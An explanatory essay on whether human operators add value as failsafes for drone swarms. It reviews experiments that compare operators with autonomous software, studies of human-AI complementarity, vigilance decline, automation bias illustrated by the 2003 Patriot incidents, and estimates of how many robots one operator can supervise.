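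An operator watching for hostile behaviour faces much the same conditions as the participants who did worst. Attacks are rare, there is a lot of information, and the operator may never find out whether a suspicious driver was a threat. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants were untrained and worked from written descriptions. But their results give little reason to trust an operator's unaided estimate of how dangerous someone is.

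*Algorithmic fairness* reports that judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on such scores over the past decade. It also describes a dispute that began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a wrongly high score. A system that predicts from the air who will be hostile could have a similar fault, which its overall accuracy would not reveal.

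### Shared motives and culture

People may still have an advantage because they resemble those they are watching. An operator who has been cold and frightened can guess, even without data on earlier hikers, that a hiker might leave a marked path to get out of the wind. People also know what others around them consider polite, shameful or urgent. If something unprecedented happens, such as a landslide that cuts the valley in two, they can imagine what they would do.

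Predicting people more accurately than artificial players does not require shared human experience. Binz and colleagues describe a study in which people watched economic games and predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player with matching statistics. They predicted the person more accurately, which suggests that they were using more than the frequency of each move. Centaur, which has never been cold or frightened, showed the same pattern when Binz and colleagues gave it the task, with 64 percent accuracy for human players and 35 percent for artificial ones.

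Software can also learn social norms from text. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various acts were, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. The comparison favours the model, because it predicted the average while the participants gave their own opinions. The model also made some strange mistakes, such as predicting a rating of 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 9 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7.

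The argument from shared culture is weakest when the operator comes from a different culture than the people being watched. The analysts in Kabul saw men loading water containers into a car and suspected explosives. Software has a related problem. Strimling and colleagues tested only American norms, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's data come mostly from rich Western countries. An operator who feels certain about a stranger's motives may be worse than an unsure operator or machine, because certainty makes it easier to act on a mistake.

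### Knowing the person

Knowledge of a particular person seems to help more with predictions further ahead. For *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 800 hours of one volunteer's life through camera glasses. At 24 moments in the recordings, AI models, four strangers and the volunteer read a list of the previous 50 events and tried to predict what the volunteer did next. A program scored the best of each predictor's three guesses from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the real action.

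The strangers averaged 0.28, the volunteer 0.34 and the best model 0.35. For actions lasting a few seconds, the strangers (0.453) did almost as well as the volunteer (0.456). For major activities, which lasted about 39 minutes on average, the strangers scored 0.156 and the volunteer 0.234. These results are only suggestive, because there were about five predictions of each type and the volunteer may have remembered some of the answers.

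The recordings also show that past habits can mislead a predictor. Sixteen of 27 changes in the volunteer's habits came within a week of the end of exams or a move for an internship. For instance, the volunteer stopped practising the guitar after moving. A program with only the earlier recordings would have kept predicting guitar practice, but a friend who knew about the move might not have.

Machines can also use personal knowledge if somebody supplies it. In one test in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted 13.6 percent of people's choices correctly when it saw only the problem. It got 43.2 percent right with details about each person and an instruction to respond as a human would, and 86.4 percent right with a record of an earlier conversation with the person. The operator's advantage may therefore come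 more from being able to talk to the hiker's sister than from understanding people better.

### People who know they are being watched

A prediction can stop being true because somebody acts on it. Suppose a poacher uses one of two paths each night, and a ranger has one drone. In the past, the poacher has taken the north path on 70 percent of nights. If the drone always watches that path, it will spot the poacher on 70 percent of nights until the poacher notices and switches to the south path, after which it will spot nobody. A drone that chooses a path at random each night, with equal chances, will spot the poacher half the time whatever the poacher does.

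The right measure is therefore how often the drone succeeds over many nights, not how well a model fits old records. The economic games do not test this ability, because the players were not reacting to the person predicting them. Binz and colleagues mention AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at an impressive level but can do little else. Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, whereas a poacher can hide, wait or go home. Much of the research on swarm operators does not address this problem. For example, targets do not try to evade the vehicles in the simulated system that Cummings and colleagues built.

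### The missing hiker

Suppose a drone over the valley detects the hiker walking towards a fork in the path 20 metres ahead. At 1.2 metres per second, the hiker will walk 6 metres in five seconds and reach the fork in about 17. A statistical movement model can make these predictions and keep correcting them. If it has data on earlier walkers, it can also estimate how likely the hiker is to take each path.

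Then cloud covers the fork and the drones lose the hiker for an hour. At 3 kilometres per hour, the hiker could be anywhere in a circle of about 28 square kilometres. Records of where lost walkers usually go can narrow the search. Suppose that, based on these records, there is a 50 percent chance that the hiker is by the stream, 30 percent near the hut and 20 percent on the ridge.

The hiker's sister now tells the operator that the hiker always climbs to get a phone signal when in trouble, which data on average walkers could not have shown. The operator judges that the ridge should therefore get four times the weight the records give it. The weights become 50, 30 and 80, or about 31, 19 and 50 percent, and the ridge goes from least to most likely.

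A person decides how much weight to give the sister's remark, and can get it wrong. If an overconfident operator multiplies the odds that the hiker is on the ridge by 20, the probability rises to about 83 percent. Suppose the drones then search the ridge and see nobody, when they would have had a 90 percent chance of finding a hiker who was there. The careful operator's estimate for the ridge falls to 9 percent, but the overconfident operator's falls only to 33 percent, and a third of the drones may stay there.

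The hiker's response to a drone also depends on who the hiker is. An adult with a broken ankle will probably wave, while a lost child who fears punishment may hide. A movement model cannot predict which response to expect if its only input is that someone is missing.

No published experiment appears to have tested how well swarm operators predict what people will do. The crossing and tray experiments each had only five or six judges, who watched one marked person at a time from close by and near ground level. Their success at reading intentions may carry over to an operator watching one person through a nearby drone, but not to one looking at a heat map of thirty drones. The difficulty with rare events and missing feedback is more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on the camera's view. A direct test would give operators and software the same drone footage and the same facts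 about the people in it, then compare their predictions with what those people did next.

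## Missions flown with and without an operator

A person could identify targets better than software and still make a mission go worse, for instance by sending away a drone that was about to find a missing hiker. To find out whether operators help, researchers have to compare whole missions flown by the machine alone, by a person in direct control, and by both together.

Suppose a rescue team flies 100 practice missions in each of three ways. The drones find the hiker in 60 missions by themselves, in 40 when a person steers them, and in 55 when the person and the drones share the work. If the team tested only the last two, it would conclude that the combination works well and miss that the drones alone succeed in five more missions. If the person steering had instead succeeded in 70, the combination would be worse than either alone, and the team should look for the problem in how the two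 share the work. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022) makes a similar point about an earthquake rescue, where a low rate of rescues does not show whether the problem lies in the swarm, the person or their interaction.

The failsafe argument depends mainly on whether an operator and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Few swarm experiments measure this. Crandall and colleagues' simulation, for example, had no operator. Even fewer also test direct control by a person, which is hard with a large swarm because nobody can steer thirty drones by hand. Experimenters usually let the person give orders to groups of robots instead.

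### How OPS-USERS plans a search

In 2012 Cummings and colleagues published an experiment with their simulated system, OPS-USERS. One person supervised a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track the hostile and unidentified ones, and destroy the hostile ones.

The vehicles bid for tasks according to how much each task would improve their own plans. Suppose a drone is close to an unsearched bay and bids 8 to search it, while the boat would have to abandon a target to get there and bids 3. When they compare bids, the drone keeps the task and the boat plans again without it. The vehicles repeat this until no two of them claim the same task. They can do this without contacting the operator, and the software could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second.

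To decide where to look, the software divides the area into cells and estimates the probability that each contains an undiscovered target. After a vehicle has observed a cell, the software multiplies that probability by the fraction of the cell that the vehicle did not see:

p(t + 1) = p(t) × (1 − f(t))

Here p is the probability and f is the fraction observed. A probability of 20 percent falls to 10 percent after a vehicle has seen half of the cell, and to zero after it has seen the whole cell. (If the vehicle found nothing in its half, an exact calculation would give 11 percent, so the shortcut is close.)

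Targets move, so the software also shifts some probability between neighbouring cells at each step. The share that goes to each neighbour is

v × Δt / (n × e)

where v is the targets' expected speed, Δt the length of the step, n the number of neighbouring cells free of obstacles, and e the length of a cell's edge. With targets moving at 2 metres per second, ten-second steps, four open neighbours and cells 100 metres wide, each neighbour receives 5 percent. Cells that the vehicles have cleared therefore slowly become worth searching again.

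The formula treats everything a vehicle has looked at as thoroughly searched. If a detector had failed in the dark, the map would still show the ground the vehicle had covered as empty. The movement model also leaves out evasion, which did not matter in the experiment because the targets followed fixed paths.

A vehicle with spare time takes the path most likely to reveal new targets. It plans only four waypoints ahead, because computing time grows exponentially with the length of the path. It may therefore keep searching a mediocre area when there is a better one beyond those waypoints. The operator sees the whole map and can add a search task in the distant area, and the vehicles then bid for that task.

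### Nine active operators and an obedient one

Thirty-one volunteers trained for about half an hour and then flew three ten-minute missions. The software offered a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission, and the volunteers could accept it, change it or ignore it. They also classified the targets the vehicles found, approved weapon launches and answered text messages.

For the baseline, one person flew 27 missions as a "perfectly obedient" operator who accepted every schedule and never added a search. This is close to the machine working alone, except that the system still required a person to approve weapon launches. The experiment did not test direct human control.

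| Measure | Active operators compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with new schedules every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement on the software, which managed 79 to 99% |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

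The operators therefore improved the search, but not the tasks that depended on fast, precise calculation. They changed about 30 percent of the schedules the software proposed. They were busy 44 percent of the time on average, and earlier studies had found that performance can drop when operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. But the missions were short, unlike the four-hour sessions in the boredom study that used the same simulation.

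The results for active operators come from only nine of the 31 volunteers. The other 22 ignored the prompts to consider new schedules or followed only some of them. The researchers excluded those 22 to measure what collaboration adds, but the nine also performed significantly better than the rest. A rescue team has to choose its operators before the mission, so the average for all 31 is more relevant to it. If the nine found 50 percent more targets than the obedient operator and the other 22 found no more, that average gain would be about 15 percent. It could be lower, because Cummings and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators who refused to collaborate with the software made the whole system perform worse.

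It is also unclear which human ability produced the gain. The researchers point to people's skill at visual search, citing Fitts's 1951 report, but the operators were choosing where to search on a map, not looking for targets in camera images. A more likely explanation is that they could see the whole map, while the software planned only four waypoints ahead. That is an advantage in planning, which is not one of the three abilities that writers credit to swarm operators. The experiment did not compare people and software at identifying targets, because only people did that job.

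Part of the gain in area searched may also have come from a poorly chosen interval between new schedules. The vehicles searched in their spare time, and they probably had more of it when new schedules arrived less often. At the 120-second interval, the software covered about as much ground without the operators' help as with it. An engineer could therefore have closed the gap in area searched by choosing that interval, although the active operators would still have found more targets.

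### Foraging with up to 200 robots

In *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), Kolling, Sycara and colleagues had 32 volunteers direct 50 to 200 simulated robots in five-minute missions. Robots collected information by staying close to objects that appeared at random places on a map. Information that no robot was collecting gradually disappeared. Each order set a group of robots to one of seven behaviours, such as spreading out or moving to a chosen point. Some volunteers selected robots by drawing a rectangle around them, while others placed beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby.

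The researchers also ran five programs with no operator. The table shows the average share of all information that 100 robots collected when volunteers operated them and when three of the programs ran instead. In the simplest program, robots moved at random. In another, they also went to any object they sensed and stayed until they had collected all its information. In the "force field" program, robots moved away from each other and from obstacles, and called their neighbours to the objects they found.

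| Map | Volunteers selecting robots | Volunteers placing beacons | Random | Random with stops | Force field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49.0% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| Two rooms | 37.5% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Scattered obstacles | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 40.0% | 60.4% |
| Rooms and corridors | 35.4% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, with no map in advance | 36.5% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% | 61.2% |

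The program that moved at random with stops scored 56 percent lower in the rooms and corridors than on the open ground, while volunteers who selected robots scored only 28 percent lower. In this sense, people adapted better to obstacles. But the volunteers started from a lower score, and on the last three maps their results did not differ significantly from those of the two random programs. The force-field program beat the volunteers on every map.

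The robots began each mission moving at random, so the "random" column also shows what an operator would have collected by doing nothing. Volunteers who selected robots collected about a quarter less than that on open ground and about a fifth more among rooms and corridors. As in the earlier calculation of missions saved and ruined, the value of intervening depended on how well the swarm did by itself.

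The volunteers could not give orders fast enough to match the programs. Kolling and colleagues estimate that copying the "random with stops" program with beacons would take about 225 actions in five minutes. Volunteers averaged 39 orders with beacons and 56 when selecting robots. Larger swarms were also harder for them. Those who selected robots collected 37.0 percent with 50 robots and 31.2 percent with 200, while the force-field program stayed at about 50 percent. The researchers made each robot weaker in larger swarms so that every swarm had similar overall capability.

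Practice may make a large difference. One person who had helped build the system collected 64 percent in the two rooms and 60 percent in the rooms and corridors, more than any of the five programs averaged on those maps. Each result came from a single mission, so luck may have contributed.

The programs also had an advantage because their designers knew the exact task. The researchers gave the volunteers only general-purpose commands because real missions can change in ways designers do not foresee. The researchers did not test an operator who supervised the force-field program and intervened only when it performed poorly, which would have been closer to a failsafe.

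### When a combination beats its better part

Most experiments on people working with AI involve tasks other than flying missions, such as classifying pictures. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

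On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at classifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People classified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They detected fake reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

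Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions mathematically. Suppose that the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Then

team's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of cases where the person rightly overrules the AI − share where the person wrongly overrules it

The team outperforms the AI alone only if the person's right corrections outnumber the wrong ones. For the team to outperform the person alone too, the AI must correct more of the person's mistakes than it introduces.

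The bird and hotel results show how hard this is, assuming for illustration that people and the AI make mistakes independently. With the birds, exactly one of them is right in about 36 percent of cases. To reach 90 percent accuracy overall, the team must choose correctly in about 86 percent of those cases, while people who always trusted themselves would be right in 61 percent. With the hotel reviews, exactly one is right in about 48 percent of cases. The team chose correctly in about 60 percent of those, but always trusting the AI would have been correct in 69 percent.

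If people and the AI make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, in several forecasting tests, current models' errors are too similar to people's to meet the conditions for a gain from combining the two. Prompts designed to make the errors more different had little effect. Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap" in medical cases, in which people correct a much stronger AI too rarely for the two together to outperform the AI alone. The same could happen with drone operators as the software improves.

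People and machines can work well together when they make different errors. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of clinicians and AI systems were more accurate than clinicians or AI systems alone. But a swarm operator usually sees the software's answer before judging it, and so may repeat its mistakes.

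### Replies and updates

The average loss in the 2024 analysis may depend on which studies it includes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out whether answers were right. When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone if participants got this feedback (g = 0.30), and did worse than the better one if they did not (g = −0.31). The estimate with feedback is uncertain, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the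 pattern.

Swarm operators learn about false alarms more reliably than about missed targets. When a drone descends to a warm shape and finds a deer, the operator learns that the detection was wrong. If the drones fly past the hiker they are searching for, the operator may never find out.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this time on generative AI. AI agents compile the update and keep it current. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results (about 9 percent) included a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether adding a person improved on the AI alone.

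In the update, combinations of people and AI did not outperform people by a wide margin on tasks that people do better than AI, whereas they did in the 2024 analysis. They did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the researchers caution that the division of work may not be the reason. The pattern fits the OPS-USERS results, where people helped to choose search areas and the software did the tracking.

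How people and AI communicate may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports that people who could converse with a language model improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, and improved even on questions the model could not answer alone. The paper also analyses experiments in which people received AI advice but could not reply. In those experiments, people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. An operator who receives a finished map from a swarm is more like the people who could not reply.

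### Swarm experiments with and without a baseline

*Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, by Popović, Schlafly and colleagues, comes close to a full three-arm comparison. Sixteen participants collected treasure in a virtual city while adversaries chased them. Three drones could show participants where people were, but could not tell adversaries from pedestrians. Each participant played under five conditions: no drones; drones that followed routes the participant drew; drones that searched areas the participant shaded; autonomous drones; and shared control, which combined the shaded areas with the drones' own priorities.

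The eight participants with little video-game experience scored highest when the drones were autonomous, and significantly higher than when they drew the routes. The eight experienced players did slightly better with shared control, but the differences between their conditions were just short of statistically significant. Nearly all participants preferred to give commands by shading areas, and only one preferred giving none. Operators' preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether their commands help. The experiment used only three drones and sixteen people, so it is weak evidence about large swarms.

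More recent swarm experiments have often compared ways for a person to control a swarm, without testing what the swarm would do alone. In *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi et al., 2026), 17 people operated a swarm with two different controllers in three environments. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) compares direct steering with giving task-level commands to a helper robot that herds the swarm. Performance with direct steering varied significantly with how tightly the swarm held together. Participants suggested combining the two methods so they could take over when the swarm split. These results can help designers choose a controller, but they don't show whether a swarm needs an operator.

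The lack of missions without an operator matters most in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-one people guided 20 simulated robots to a target past hazards that the robots could not detect. At least one robot finished within 12 metres of the target in 98 percent of the missions, and the swarm lost no more than half of its robots in 94 percent. But the robots also searched for the target by themselves, so some might have reached it without an operator.

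Even with such a baseline, better results from the operators would mostly have shown the value of the hazard warnings, which only they received. The warnings included grid coordinates, so a fairer baseline would have software pass them straight to the robots. The sister's remark about the hut is different, because somebody has to work out what it means for the search.

### What an old baseline can show

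The gain of up to 50 percent in OPS-USERS was measured against 2012 software running on a Pentium 4 computer. Faster hardware alone would not have removed the software's short planning horizon. If a vehicle can choose among eight directions at each waypoint, four waypoints give 4,096 possible paths. A computer 1,000 times faster could look only about three waypoints further ahead in the same time. A better search method might look much further, which would leave the operator less to add.

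Even within one year, the choice of baseline can change whether operators appear to help. In the experiment by Kolling and colleagues, volunteers who selected robots in an environment of rooms and corridors scored about 6 percentage points more than robots moving at random, but about 5 points less than the force-field program.

An operator's win over old software is therefore weak evidence that operators would beat current software. A loss to old software is more informative because newer programs should be at least as hard to beat, although better software can also help the operator by taking over routine orders or pointing out where the swarm is performing poorly. The results about people themselves should stay valid longer, since better drones alone will not enable a volunteer who manages 56 orders in five minutes to manage 225.

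## Whether an operator notices errors in time

The volunteers who directed swarms in five- and ten-minute missions always had something to do. An operator serving as a failsafe, however, may wait for hours while the drones work properly, then have a minute to notice that something is wrong. To correct the error, the operator must be looking at the right part of the screen, be prepared to doubt the software and have time to act.

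### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), still the standard reference on the subject, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that engineers create when they automate a job because people do it unreliably. They leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. The operator's work therefore includes the rare, hard cases, with little practice for them because the machine handles the easy ones.

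Errors become harder for an operator to notice as software improves. Suppose an operator reviews 60 of a swarm's decisions in each shift. If the software is wrong one time in ten, the operator sees about six mistakes per shift and learns what they look like. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the operator sees one mistake about every 17 shifts. The swarm with the better software is much safer, but its operator is probably worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

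Watching for rare events is also hard in itself. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

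Even trained professionals can fail to notice errors in time. Hart gives the example of two Northwest Airlines pilots who overshot their destination by 150 miles in 2009 while the aircraft largely flew itself.

### Four hours with little to do

The experiment by Mastracchio and colleagues, which Steane and colleagues cite on what people do better than drones, is much better evidence about attention. Hart's thesis describes it in detail. Thirty people, seated three to a room, each supervised four simulated vehicles. They had snacks, phones, magazines and a second screen with internet access. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour.

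The mission required people to work for less than 2 percent of the time, but they found more to do and worked for about 11 percent, whether the software asked for their input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Video recordings showed that they gave the task their full attention for 34 percent of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22 percent, and did not watch it for the other 44 percent. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention declined during the first half of the session and then levelled off.

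More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, and five destroyed neither. People who paid full attention for longer tended to score better, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and fell just short of statistical significance.

The winner gave the task full attention 75 percent of the time. The runner-up, who scored almost as well, spent about two hours in a political argument but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour. Mastracchio and colleagues report that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the session, although it was three of the five in the ranking in Hart's thesis. They conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

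How long an operator looks away at a time affects whether they notice a fault in time, even if their total attention stays the same. Suppose two operators each ignore the screen half the time, and a fault becomes irreversible after two minutes. If one alternates between a minute away and a minute watching, that operator sees every fault in time. The other, who alternates between an hour away and an hour watching, sees only about 52 percent of faults in time.

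But this does not show that distracted operators make good failsafes. The runner-up was one person, whose habit the researchers noticed only after seeing the scores. The scores measured how quickly people found and destroyed targets. A target that someone overlooked for ten minutes was usually still there, so a late response lowered the score without ruining the mission. The software also prompted many of the actions. Reaction times to these prompts generally fell over the four hours, even as attention declined, so people can apparently respond quickly to a request while watching less. The scores did not measure whether anyone noticed faults that the software did not announce.

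Operators who spent more time working found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked known targets less well. Each additional percentage point of time spent working was associated with a drop of about 0.64 points in tracking. Hart attributes this to operators repeatedly interrupting software that tracked targets better on its own. An operator who intervenes to stay awake may therefore do some harm.

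How much people's attention wanders also depends on who they are. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, reports a follow-up in which nine MIT students, who each completed two four-hour sessions, were distracted only 12 percent of the time. Most had scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they get bored, and each earned $400, compared with $125 in the first experiment.

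Even these students watched less in their second session. Several said they now knew the system and needed less monitoring to feel that they were meeting their objectives. That may have been sensible, since the simulation had given them little trouble. A professional operator could reach the same conclusion over hundreds of uneventful shifts, and the effect of the pay and novelty that helped the students concentrate would fade.

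### Automation bias

An operator who is watching may still accept a wrong answer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. It can be hard to distinguish from sensible trust. If software is right 99 times in 100, an operator who approves everything is right just as often but catches none of the mistakes.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and tested how suggestions from an AI system or a human analyst affected their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was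 and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake. The experiment compared different people, so it does not show that teaching someone about AI would move that person along the same curve. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a brief introduction to a swarm's software will make an operator suitably sceptical. Riedl and Weidmann's results for people who could not reply to AI advice also suggest that the advice can displace their own judgement.

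The best-known military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks and classifies objects in the sky. Its crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

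The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado once it changed course.

The crew had little evidence against the classification, so automation bias is only part of the explanation. The Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery was also still waiting for its full communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the surrounding air traffic than it should have had. A more sceptical crew might have waited a little longer, but it would have had few ways to check the classification.

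On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. The people in charge thought they still had to decide whether to fire, and did not realize they needed to stop a launch already under way.

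The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war its crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. When nearly everything in view is harmless, as with the 10 sought vehicles among 1,000, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms.

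The crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct data from its system, while the Patriot crews acted on incorrect data from theirs. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would not have saved the Tornado. Operators need a way to tell whether the system's data is correct, and enough time to use it.

### How many robots one person can attend to

Engineers estimate how many robots an operator can handle with a number called *fan-out*:

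fan-out = NT / IT + 1

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. The *fan-out*, the number of robots one operator can manage, is NT/IT + 1. If a drone can manage alone for five minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11, because the operator can attend to ten other drones before the first needs help again. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner et al., 2023) cites earlier work in which one person could command eight to twelve robots.

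Suppose that 100 robots each raise a question every 20 minutes, and that the operator takes 15 seconds to answer one. Five questions arrive each minute, but the operator can answer only four, so the backlog grows by one question a minute. After an hour, 60 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

If each robot stops until it gets an answer, the queue levels off at about 20 robots, because waiting robots don't raise new questions. Each is idle for about five minutes at a time. The other 80 keep working, which is close to the 81 the formula predicts (1,200/15 + 1).

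Delays begin well before the operator reaches full capacity, because questions do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes the same time to answer, the average wait is

wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where s is the time per answer and ρ is the share of the operator's time that the questions take up. With 15-second answers and one question per robot every 20 minutes, the results are:

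| Robots | Share of time busy | Average wait before the operator starts on a question |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 8 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 23 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 68 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 143 seconds |
| 100 | More than 100% | Keeps growing |

Going from 72 robots to 76 doubles the wait. Cummings and colleagues cite studies suggesting that performance drops once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time, which would make 56 robots the practical limit here. The waits are also averages that assume questions arrive independently. If a gust of wind disturbs thirty drones at once, the operator gets thirty questions together, and the last one waits more than seven minutes.

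In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme consider neglect time and interaction time useful but too simple to describe such systems. Their model also includes how long an operator takes to decide which vehicle needs attention and how the operator sets priorities. If choosing the next robot takes five seconds, each question takes 20 seconds instead of 15, and the fan-out falls from 81 to 61. An operator who sets priorities poorly may leave an urgent question waiting behind ten trivial ones, even with enough time to answer them all.

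Fan-out measures how many drones one person can keep busy, not whether that person would notice if one of them went wrong. Group orders appear to remove the limit because they can make fan-out very high. If one 30-second order sends 20 drones to search an area for ten minutes, the operator has spent 1.5 seconds on each drone, which gives a fan-out of about 400.

A failsafe must also deal with robots that need help but send no alert. An operator who inspects 100 robots for five seconds each needs more than eight minutes to check them all, so a fault that appears at a random moment goes unseen for about four minutes on average. Like the watchman in the INERIS example, a competent operator may still arrive late. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues note in *Show Me What's Wrong* that timely warnings seem to help people monitor several robots, but software can warn only of problems it has detected.

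Inspecting robots one by one also will not reveal every fault in a swarm. Each of the drones hovering over the resting deer would pass a five-second check, because each is working normally. The operator has to look at the whole map to see that a third of the swarm is in the wrong place.

### One person and more than 100 robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise a large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021 two teams took fleets of ground robots and drones to a mock town at Fort Campbell. The robots searched buildings, gathered information and looked for a high-value target, while simulated enemies and bombs disabled some of them.

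Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report the first team's results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and answer "Yes!" Two people took turns as swarm commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. On one day, a single commander had 91 real and 30 simulated vehicles available and deployed 103 of them over a two-hour shift.

The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Across twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1 percent) were above the threshold for overload. None was low enough to count as underload, the problem Hart's participants had. The estimates are approximate. The headset prevented the researchers from measuring visual workload, an important part of the job, so they used a value from a model of a different task. Stress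 also seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort.

The commanders launched stages of a plan that the team had prepared and added orders, such as to survey a building, but did not steer individual robots. Software usually chose which robots to send, and the robots planned their own routes. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

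When the commanders had to choose vehicles themselves, the job became much harder. One called the work tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. On one shift, a commander had to launch only the simulated drones from a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people working there.

The commanders also had help from safety spotters who watched the robots in the field, staff who changed batteries, and a colleague who told the commander which plans and orders to issue. The experimenter relayed messages between the commander and the rest of the team. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Their success shows what experts can do, but it is weaker evidence of how an operator with a few weeks' training would manage.

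Printed codes, somewhat like QR codes, represented people, bombs and other objects. The robots' software looked up what each code meant, so the commander did not have to identify targets from pictures, either. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and network capacity was limited.

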